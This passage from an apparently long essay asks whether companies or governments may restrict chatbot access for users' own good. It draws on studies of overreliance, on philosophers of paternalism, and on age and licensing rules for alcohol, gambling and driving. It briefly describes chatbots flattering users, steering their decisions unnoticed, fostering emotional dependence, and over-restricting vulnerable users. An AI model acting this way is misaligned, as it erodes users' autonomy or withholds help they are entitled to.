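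Testing a user before each question would be intolerable and would still miss changes within a conversation. A test when Adam Raine first used ChatGPT would have assessed his ability to use a study aid, not his ability to handle the later conversations.

A single test could still work if one general skill protected people in all these conversations, just as the same driving skills apply on motorways and in car parks. People who want to license chatbot users assume that AI literacy is such a skill.

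### Proposals for a user licence

*The AI Driver's Licence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring a licence to use advanced AI systems. Applicants would take an online course, pass an online test and show valid identification. This would take 5 to 12 hours and cost little. The licence would be permanent unless new models required new training. An international body would define the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and AI companies would face penalties for serving unlicensed users.

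The scheme is mainly intended to prevent malicious use and accidents within organisations. In *Do we need a "License" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, a Gulf News opinion piece, Al Hamadi raises the idea of a licence that would also protect users. He suggests that some form of certification could encourage responsible use as chatbots become more capable and people more addicted to them.

A licence has some advantages. It would require only a few hours, and a compulsory course would reach people who would never choose to take one. Unlike an age limit, it is also a condition that most adults could meet with some effort. *The AI Driver's Licence* acknowledges that licensing has sometimes driven trade onto the black market and sometimes served mainly to keep competitors out.

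Since a capable attacker could pass the test, the scheme's value depends mostly on how well it protects ordinary users. It would apply to systems in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. That category mostly covers particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and would not clearly include asking a chatbot about chest pain. A better definition could fix that, but a more basic question is whether people who know more about AI come to less harm. Several experiments provide evidence on this.

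### What goes wrong between people and a capable model

The largest of these experiments concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a student suddenly developing a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

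When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. In this study, people denied access to the chatbots by a licensing scheme would, on average, have done at least as well without them.

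Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, probably because users had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those users added more later. Users then left many of the models' correct suggestions off their final lists. The models suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions on users' final lists, so users were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

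A more skilful user might have avoided both mistakes by describing every symptom and asking which explanation was the most dangerous. But Bean and colleagues randomised access to chatbots, not training, so their main results can't show whether training would have helped. The models also caused some of the failures. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A doctor would have asked questions instead of relying on the patient to know what matters, and a chatbot can be built to do the same.

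The three models are now more than two years old, so the exact figures probably don't describe current products. But the study does show that users don't always benefit from a model's knowledge. It also gives a reason to doubt that scepticism is the main skill they need, because someone who had pasted in the whole scenario and believed the answer would, on average, have done better than most of the participants.

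### Whether AI literacy reduces overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. The best case for training comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later, 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out something important.

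Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the bad questions, while the others accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely as the others to follow it up with another question (59% compared with 28%). Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

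Shorter training has done worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a text about ChatGPT's workings, limits and proper use or a brief general introduction. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% in the other group. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

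Peters and Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI system that was helping them classify shapes. This did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*. More specific training may work better. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask about riskier problems without changing their willingness to ask about minor ones. That is the right pattern, but the trial measured what people intended to do, and they may act differently when they are worried.

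Other researchers have compared people who already differ in AI literacy. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 Americans use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. On average they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, which is weak evidence that AI literacy causes overconfidence. None of the three kinds of literacy that people reported was related to how many problems they solved, which is stronger evidence against using questionnaires to measure competence.

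Surveys of students give equally mixed results. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students who depended on chatbots felt more capable as writers, and that those who relied on them more thought their work more original. Among the more AI-literate, the first link was slightly weaker and the second slightly stronger, but these differences explained less than 1% of the variation in each case. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (2026) found that students who turned to AI early reported more harm to their learning, especially if they were good at evaluating its answers. Perhaps those students were better at noticing the harm.

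### Whether experts catch the errors

Professional expertise protects people more clearly, but only in part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

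Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that gave some AI-trained physicians flawed recommendations from a language model and others recommendations without errors. The flawed recommendations made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate. Every physician in the trial had been trained, so the trial doesn't measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

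Experts also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians lost most of the model's advantage through how they used it or failed to use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they also receive AI-literacy training.

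These results count against treating a professional qualification as proof that someone can use a chatbot safely, even in their own field. The qualification is even weaker evidence outside that field. For example, a radiologist's training gives no special protection against bad advice about pensions.

### What a competence test would have to predict

To justify refusing someone access, a competence test would have to predict whether they will act on wrong answers that could hurt them. It would also have to predict whether they will accept correct ones. Otherwise, it would reward the blanket suspicion that the students in Puppart and Aru's study learned. These predictions would need to hold for subjects not on the test, for later versions of the chatbot, and for days when the person is ill or grieving.

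Questionnaires are a poor test of competence with chatbots. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers about their understanding of AI and their own thinking predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor their scores. Pupils who were better at telling good questions from bad ones did score higher, and a practical exam of that skill is the most promising candidate for a licence. But the researchers measured the skill and the scores in the same session, on the same six problems, and a pupil who can spot a badly worded science question may still believe a chatbot's flattery.

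General reasoning ability may predict more. In *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an optional AI assistant that they had secretly programmed to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people worked alone if the assistant was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or had lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were more likely to go along with the assistant. A company could in theory screen for these traits, but that would mean requiring an intelligence test for a product that many people use because they find such problems hard, and denying them the 25-point gain from correct answers.

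Changing the product may protect users more than restricting who can use it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks while different techniques were used to make them stop and think. Having them examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. People's familiarity with AI and their habits of thought affected whether they changed their minds, but overreliance depended mainly on which technique was used.

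None of these studies followed people who passed or failed a test to see who later came to harm, so a company that turned the baker away would not yet have evidence that it had protected him.

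## When restricting people for their own good is justified

Even if a company had evidence that people like the baker come to harm with chatbots, it would need a reason to make the decision for him. He is an adult, and he can reply that his mistakes are his own business. An argument for overruling him needs at least five premises:

1. Chatbots do serious harm, which falls mainly on an identifiable group.
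2. That group's choice to use chatbots is not informed or voluntary enough to settle the matter.
3. A test can find the members of the group.
4. Restricting them leaves them better off than the alternatives would.
5. The cost to everyone else is proportionate.

The conclusion is that a company or government may restrict the group's access to chatbots for its members' own good. Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 depend mostly on evidence, and later sections test them. Premise 2 also depends on facts, but how informed and voluntary a choice must be is a moral question that philosophers have long disagreed about.

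### What makes the argument valid

The premises must all be about the same people. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are in crisis, and that five of those 20 are under 18. The company shows that people in crisis suffer most of the harm, that under-18s choose less carefully than adults, and that it can recognise under-18s from photographs. Together these findings don't justify an age rule, even though each seems to support a premise, because the rule would miss 15 of the 20 people in crisis.

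The argument also needs a moral principle, because facts about harm alone do not justify interference. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism as, roughly, interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. His later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name adds that the person has not consented. It counts imposing requirements or conditions as a clear case of interference, so an age check meant to protect the user would be paternalistic. A rule that keeps a suspected attacker off a chatbot would not be, because it protects other people. A warning label would not be either, since it only gives users information they would presumably want.

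Dworkin accepts some paternalism, on two conditions. The authorities must produce strong evidence of the harm and its probability. And if an alternative would achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must use it, even if it is expensive. So if a better-trained model would protect the bereaved lawyer as well as a ban would, premise 4 is false, whatever the training costs.

On the burden of proof, Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." A test for a rare trait can wrongly restrict far more people than that ratio allows. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 users had the trait, the company wrongly restricted eleven people for each one it caught. Losing part of a chatbot is much milder than losing one's liberty, so nobody should apply the ratio mechanically. But the restriction does not protect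 those eleven people. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when protecting some people means restricting others, and he suggests that it may need stronger reasons because the others are not even being restricted for their own good. Premise 5 is included to account for these people.

### Mill's harm principle and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to compel a person only to stop him from harming someone else. The person's own good, Mill wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may still reason or plead with him.

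Mill made an exception for children and anyone else below the legal age of adulthood, because people who still need others to take care of them also need protection from their own actions. He also thought a passer-by may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river."

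John Stuart Mill thought it was justified to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. But when harm was possible but not certain, Mill thought only the person taking the risk could judge whether it was worth it, so others should warn him and not stop him. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought. Chatbots harm some people some of the time, and there is usually time for a warning. On Mill's view, then, a company should warn most adults and may restrict only people who are unable to use the warning.

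Mill took a similar view of poisons. He thought the law could require a label, because any buyer would want to know that the contents are poisonous. But requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poisons more expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with legitimate uses. Requiring chatbot users to hold a licence is open to the same objection.

### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

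Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a general test. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when brief intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. This view is called soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also allows interference with the fully voluntary choices of competent adults.

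Feinberg thought voluntariness was a matter of degree, and that ignorance, compulsion, excitement, drink and immaturity reduce it. According to the philosopher Richard Arneson in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg later held that a choice need only be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale for competence is similar.

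Feinberg imagined a man called Roe who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe believes the drug is harmless, the state may back the doctor's refusal, because Roe has not chosen the harm. If Roe says he wants to be harmed, his request is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong with him, though he must have a chance to convince an impartial panel otherwise. Feinberg found the case most troublesome if Roe says the pleasure is worth the risk. He thought the state could hardly overrule a considered view of life unless the risk was so unreasonable that it cast doubt on whether Roe was choosing freely.

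The baker who thinks that ChatGPT copies a reliable encyclopedia is like the Roe who thinks the drug is harmless. His mistake is a reason to correct him, and to restrict him only if that fails. Feinberg's standard example of a person we can presume has something wrong with him is a man about to chop off his own hand. Chatbot use alone is weaker grounds for that presumption, since about half of American adults use chatbots. The presumption would have to rest on the user's condition or on a particular request.

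Feinberg added that a drunk or mentally ill person should be free to walk home along a safe road, because even choices that are far from voluntary deserve protection from interference unless they are dangerous. Most of what a vulnerable person does with a chatbot is similarly safe. Premise 2 might therefore justify withholding one kind of answer, but rarely excluding someone from the whole product.

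Chatbots might also make their users' choices less voluntary. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In "stealth influence", a chatbot's warmth and framing push a user towards a decision without her noticing. In "substitution", the chatbot replaces her own reasoning over long use, until she stops consulting people who might disagree with her. The paper concludes that a user's apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy.

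If that is right, premise 2 may be true of many people who seem to choose freely. But any heavy user could come under this kind of influence, so the premise does not identify a group to restrict. Disregarding what users say is also dangerous. Feinberg insisted that people must be able to rebut the presumption that their choice is not their own, and they can't if nothing they say counts as evidence.

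### Whether the argument needs premise 2

Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that interfering with people's voluntary choices can be justified. She thinks autonomy is "not all that valuable", because people reason badly and often fail to reach their own goals. She would grab a friend's arm if he was about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and didn't believe her warning. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar, and she would ban cigarettes. Her test is whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological ones.

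Conly also argues that no clear line separates voluntary choices from involuntary ones, or informed people from uninformed ones. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet "sort of know" that it is dangerous. The same could be said of someone who has read that chatbots make mistakes and trusts them anyway. But voluntariness still matters, because differences of degree can be large. A man who has thought about a risk for a month is choosing more freely than one who has not slept for four days.

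On Conly's view, the case for restricting chatbots would not need premise 2, but her reasons give little support for restricting only some users. She describes bad reasoning as a general human problem, "not the peculiar property of one kind of person". This suggests rules for all users, such as a ban on chatbots that pose as therapists. A cost-benefit test could still favour a rule for a small group if the harm were concentrated in that group, because the rule would inconvenience fewer people. That would depend on the evidence for premises 1 and 3.

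Arneson offers fairness as a different reason to drop premise 2. Some people, through no fault of their own, are worse than others at making choices. They gain most from sensible restrictions, while good choosers gain little, so he calls opposition to paternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy also denies that paternalism requires incapacity, and thinks its basis is empathy or love.

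Arneson's point counts against the view that leaving people alone is always kinder. But it supports a restriction only if the rule-makers choose better than the people they restrict, and only if what they take away was doing more harm than good. Poor choosers may also have the fewest other sources of advice. Kennedy's appeal to empathy has a similar problem, because people at a company can empathize with millions of strangers without knowing what is good for each of them. Keeping premise 2 gives competent adults some protection even when others misjudge what is good for them.

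### Objections to restricting a group

Many philosophers object that restricting competent adults for their own good fails to respect them as equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians argue that such restrictions treat people merely as means to their own good, when they are entitled to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. In a review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin compares this entitlement to the right to vote, which democracies do not take away from ill-informed citizens.

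Conly replies that letting a friend drink antifreeze by mistake isn't respectful. Soft paternalists can agree, because the friend hasn't chosen to drink antifreeze. But a rule for a group also covers members who know what they are choosing. If a company restricts a man because he has schizophrenia, even though he has been well for ten years and knows what he is choosing, neither argument addresses his complaint.

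He might also find it insulting. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, asks why paternalism hurts even when the motive is kind, and argues that care and concern make the paternalist less blameworthy. This excuses an anxious daughter more than a company using a classifier. Mill's example also gives reason to be wary of classifying people as immature. He complained that limiting the number of beer houses treated workers as children, yet he excluded whole societies he considered backward from his principle of liberty and defended despotism over "barbarians".

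A test can humiliate people by making them reveal what they would rather hide. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised this objection to theories of justice that would require untalented people to tell the state they lack talent. *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* replies that people in an ideal egalitarian society would not judge one another by their marketable talents, so revealing a lack of talent would not be shameful. Chatbot users don't live in that society, and someone can still lose a job over a psychiatric diagnosis. A company could spare users the disclosure and the insult by adjusting the chatbot without telling them, but then they would have no chance to object.

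Restrictions on chatbots also cut people off from information and conversation, which have moral value whether or not a constitution protects them. Mill argued that if people may do something at their own risk, they must also be free to discuss it and seek advice. Withholding information makes especially little sense when the concern is that people are choosing without enough of it. For example, a chatbot that won't discuss drugs can't correct a teenager who is wrong about a drug's dangers.

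Mill was less sure about advisers who profit from their advice. He left open whether a law that allows gambling should punish people who keep gambling houses. But he thought alcohol dealers' interest in heavy drinking was a "real evil" that justified restricting them. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a similar interest in heavy use. This partly answers the objection, because what the company's chatbot says deserves less protection than what a friend says. But it does not justify stopping a user from listening.

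People may also need to take risks to learn. Pope lists the developmental value of choice among the standard arguments against hard paternalism, and Feinberg warned that adults treated like children lose the ability to judge for themselves. A girl kept off chatbots until she turned 18 would start using them without practice or supervision.

But people learn only from mistakes they survive and notice. A baker who puts too much salt in a cake finds out at once, whereas a man who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years. Dworkin thought rational people would accept some protection, as a kind of insurance, against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. That would leave plenty of smaller risks to learn from. A chatbot can also give users practice in judging for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations can disempower users,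 also gives examples of empowering replies, such as advising someone to check with a doctor or asking what matters most to her.

A last objection is that the company that makes a chatbot has the duty to prevent harm, so it should fix its product instead of turning users away. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating chatbots as fiduciaries, which must put a client's interests first, as lawyers must. Companies could still try to keep users engaged, but only where that served the users. Even Conly would rather act against makers than users. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she would ban the production and import of cigarettes instead of pursuing smokers.

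Companies can reply that a duty of care sometimes requires them to treat users differently. Weight-loss advice suited to the girl recovering from anorexia would fail most of the other people who ask for it. A fiduciary, too, does not always do what the client asks. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests weighing how severe, likely and immediate a harm is and whether it affects other people, while keeping the agent an adviser. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to decide that a user's long-term flourishing outweighs what the user says they want. It lists companies, communities and democratic institutions as candidates but does not choose among them.

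Giving the duty to the maker therefore makes premise 4 harder to establish, though it doesn't eliminate paternalism. A company that hasn't tried to make its product safe can't claim that restricting people is the best alternative. Overly strict restrictions can also backfire. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which studies how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, notes that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find a way around them, while complying with every request fails the duty of care.

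### Why children are treated differently

Most people who reject paternalism towards adults accept it towards children. Dworkin's reason is that children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions. A young child, for example, finds it very hard to give up something now for something better later. The burden of proof is therefore reversed for children, and anyone who opposes a protective rule must explain why the child should decide.

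The justification for restricting a child also depends on what the child will later think. Dworkin describes the restriction as a parent's wager that the child will eventually see it was wise. Later gratitude does not justify restricting adults in the same way. A six-year-old does not yet have the authority to choose for his future self, but Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, a competent adult does, so the state may not stop young adults from smoking just because they will regret it at fifty.

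This reason weakens as the child grows up, because it rests on capacities that develop gradually. A parent who keeps a six-year-old away from a companion chatbot can expect the child to approve once grown. The parent of a 17-year-old has less reason to expect this, because the 17-year-old is already nearly an adult and disagrees. Feinberg thought that after a certain point even children should not be treated as children, or they would never become responsible adults. The confident 17-year-old may have passed that point for using a chatbot for homework and most conversation, though perhaps not for a simulated romance.

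Dworkin describes a wager made by a parent, and a company is in a weaker position to make it. A parent usually knows the child and will be there to see how the bet turns out, while a company knows only the child's age, or an estimate of it, and may earn money from the outcome. This is a reason to let parents adjust restrictions for their own children, if the parents can be trusted.

### Three cases

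Suppose a man entering a manic episode asks ChatGPT for a plan to invest all his savings by Friday. He has not slept for days and is certain the plan will work. He fits Mill's exception for states of excitement, and his choice falls far short of Feinberg's standard, which is high here because he could lose everything. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgments that are mistaken by a person's own standards from those mistaken only by someone else's. If this man is normally cautious with money, his plan is a mistake by his own standards.

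Premise 2 is true of him this week, which supports restricting him for about as long as the episode lasts. Dworkin proposes an enforced waiting period for irreversible decisions made in temporary states such as great fear or depression, and the same reasoning covers mania. The chatbot could decline to write the plan, urge him to wait and suggest that he call someone he trusts, while still helping him with anything harmless. He could also arrange this restriction himself while he is well. This reasoning doesn't support a rule against people with bipolar disorder in general, because they may go years without an episode.

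A harder case is a lonely widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, knows that it is a machine, and prefers it to the company he could have at his local club. His children think he is wasting his last years. He resembles the Roe who accepts a risk for the sake of pleasure, and if he is making a mistake, it may be one only by his children's standards. Arneson believes that some lives are objectively better than others, and could perhaps justify pushing him towards the club. Conly would find that harder to justify, because she wants to help people reach their own goals, and company isn't one of his.

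Interviews in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) show a similar conflict over chatbot use by people with cognitive impairments. Carers and professionals worried that chatbots would displace already fragile relationships, and they valued features that limited use. The users did not always welcome the interruptions, particularly when the chatbot was easier to reach than other people. If their objections deserve weight, the same objections from users without cognitive impairments deserve more.

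The chatbot may still have partly shaped the widower's preference by flattering him until ordinary people seem dull. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. If he tries to stop and can't, or deceives himself about his use, his choice is less voluntary and the case for limiting it is stronger. Until then, the company may remind him about the club and should not design the chatbot to keep him from leaving, but it has no good reason to deny him access.

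The third case is a 15-year-old girl who asks a chatbot what to do about her father, who hits her. She is a child, so premise 2 is easy to accept in general. But she needs protection from her father much more than from her own decisions. Asking for advice about abuse is sensible, and Feinberg's rule protects even immature choices unless they are dangerous.

Premise 4 probably fails for her too. Mill excluded children from his principle because other people take care of them, but that care has failed in her home. He also complained that the law gave men nearly despotic power within their families, and thought the state had a duty to watch closely over any power it let one person hold over another. If the chatbot turns her away, she may have nobody else she dares to ask. It could give her bad advice, such as telling her to confront her father alone, so the company should make sure it directs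 her to a helpline and to an adult outside the home. Requiring a parent's permission would leave the decision to her father, and alerting her parents could put her in more danger than any answer from the chatbot.

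## How other products are restricted by user

Chatbot restrictions are too new for anyone to know whether they leave users better off. Governments have restricted other products by user for much longer, and in some cases researchers have counted the deaths, crashes or pregnancies that followed. Governments have restricted alcohol and tobacco by age, gambling by vulnerability, driving by competence, investing by wealth and knowledge, and drugs by medical risk.

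### Alcohol and tobacco

Shops enforce a minimum drinking age by looking at the buyer's face and, if in doubt, checking an identity card. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), Carpenter and Dobkin compared Americans just below the drinking age of 21 with those just above it, who differ in little else. They found that people drank on 21% more days once they turned 21, and that their death rate rose by 9%, mainly because of road crashes, alcohol overdoses and suicides. The limit therefore seems to prevent deaths among people just under 21, though the comparison can't show whether waiting makes them safer drinkers later.

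Age limits on tobacco appear to work too. Several American states and cities raised the minimum age for buying it to 21 before the federal government did so in 2019. In *Tobacco-21 laws and young adult smoking*, Friedman, Buckell and Sindelar (2019) found that these laws reduced the odds of recent smoking by 39% among 18-to-20-year-olds who had tried cigarettes.

These limits work even though the checks often fail. Under a federal programme called Synar, American states send teenagers into shops to try to buy tobacco. Shops sold it to them in about 40% of attempts in 1997 and in under 10% by the early 2010s. Even at 10%, a teenager who tried ten shops would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, if each shop's decision were independent, and he could also ask an older friend. But a limit can reduce drinking or smoking just by making alcohol or tobacco harder to get, and wrongly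 refusing an adult does little harm. A 25-year-old without her card can go home to fetch it, and she can still buy food in the meantime. Websites that must now check ages for pornography or social media have no cashier to look at the customer.

### Gambling

British gamblers can identify themselves as vulnerable by registering with Gamstop, a free service that excludes them from all licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years. In an Ipsos evaluation summarised by Gamstop (2024), 55% of users said they had registered to stop gambling online altogether. Three-quarters had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling entirely, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). By mid-2026, 614,738 people were on the register, and more than half had chosen the five-year term.

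Ipsos relied on what users said about themselves. People who register have usually decided to stop already, and some would have managed it without help, so the 75% doesn't measure how many people Gamstop stopped. Users can also gamble on sites Gamstop doesn't cover. Of more than 4,600 users in the evaluation, 8% said they had used unlicensed or illegal sites, according to a Gamstop newsletter. SBC News reports in *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) that many such sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos", so the register has given them a way to find customers who are trying to quit.

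Self-exclusion has a mixed record elsewhere. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critical review, cites a study of people who had signed lifetime exclusion agreements. Over an average of six years, only 13% had not gambled at all, but someone who gambles once in six years may still have benefited greatly. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, one study found that symptoms of problem gambling fell in the six months after people excluded themselves, though by less among the fifth who tried to break the agreement. In another study, about a third of the members of a multi-venue scheme gambled at one of its venues anyway. Swedes interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reported major benefits from their national register, but wanted it to cover overseas sites.

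Some support services therefore add more barriers. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that combining Gamstop with blocking software and counselling is working. The evaluation draws on surveys, a group session with 55 people and the partners' own monitoring data, and assesses what users thought the combination had done for them. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar gamblers who did not use the combination.

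Self-exclusion misses anyone who doesn't ask for it, so Britain's Gambling Commission also plans to check high-spending customers for signs of debt. Under the plan described in *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026), when a customer's net deposits pass a threshold, the gambling company will obtain a limited report from a credit reference agency, covering defaults, arrears and debt management plans. The threshold will start at £5,000 in 24 hours, which fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed, and eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. It will be lower for people under 25. Customers who pass the threshold can still gamble, but if they are in financial difficulty, the company may send them fewer promotional offers or help them set a deposit limit.

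The Commission tested the checks in a pilot whose second stage alone covered 860,000 accounts, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, reports that less than 3% of active accounts would need a check, and that agencies could complete 97% of these without asking the customer for anything. About one account in 1,000 would need a check that couldn't be done automatically, compared with the six in 1,000 the government had expected. Some of the customers who couldn't be checked automatically had recently moved to Britain or changed their names, and others had given the company incomplete details.

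Customers in the pilot were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. High spending is therefore a useful first filter for financial trouble. No company acted on the results, so the pilot tested whether the checks were practical, not whether they reduced harm. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), described the pilot as "beset by unresolved issues". Gambling companies have complained that credit agencies can disagree about the same person. Rhodes replies that the differences most likely come from timing or from underestimating a customer's difficulties, which would lead the checks to miss people in trouble more often than to restrict people wrongly. According to Tupikova's *Gambling Commission Forms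 Financial Risk Check Groups* (2026), the Commission still had not set a start date in November and said it would confirm one at the end of the year.

### Driving

Drivers must pass a test of competence, and many places also restrict new drivers after they pass. Under graduated licensing, a novice first drives with supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and later without restrictions. Every American state adopted some version of this system between 1996 and 2011.

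Most studies of graduated licensing have found fewer crashes among the youngest drivers. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared state laws from 1996 to 2007, using crash rates among drivers aged 30 to 59 to allow for other changes on the roads. Drivers aged 15 to 17 had 30% fewer fatal crashes under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. Studies described in NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) found a smaller reduction, of 8 to 14% at ages 16 and 17. None of this evidence comes from randomised trials. A 2011 review of 34 studies from four countries also found fewer crashes among teenagers, according to *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a summary of reviews. An earlier review of seven studies had found no reduction.

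Graduated licensing has worse results at 18, when the restrictions usually end. Masten and colleagues linked it to 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. MDedge reports 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18, so the increase offset about four-fifths of the reduction. Masten called this a "washout", according to HCPLive's *Limitations for teen drivers effective at 16 but not at 18*.

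Nobody has established why. Young people may reach 18 with less experience of driving alone at night. They may also wait until 18 to get a licence, because most states exempt new drivers of that age from the restrictions, as *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* explains. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 136,643 young people, found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete driver training, did better on the licence exam than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. A chatbot rule that ends at 18 might similarly delay users' first mistakes until nobody is supervising them.

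Northern Ireland introduced graduated licensing on October 1, 2026, as the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) had announced. Learners must now train for at least six months, and new drivers face limits on carrying passengers of a similar age, according to Brake's *Now we must follow the example*. It is too early to measure the results, but the case for the scheme is clear from NISRA's *Young drivers over-represented in road collision statistics* (2026). In 2024, drivers aged 17 to 23 held 8% of licences but caused 24% of the collisions that killed or seriously injured someone, so each was about three and a half times as likely as an older driver to cause one. Older drivers still caused three-quarters of these collisions, which is why everyone has to pass a driving test and obey the speed limit.

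### Investing

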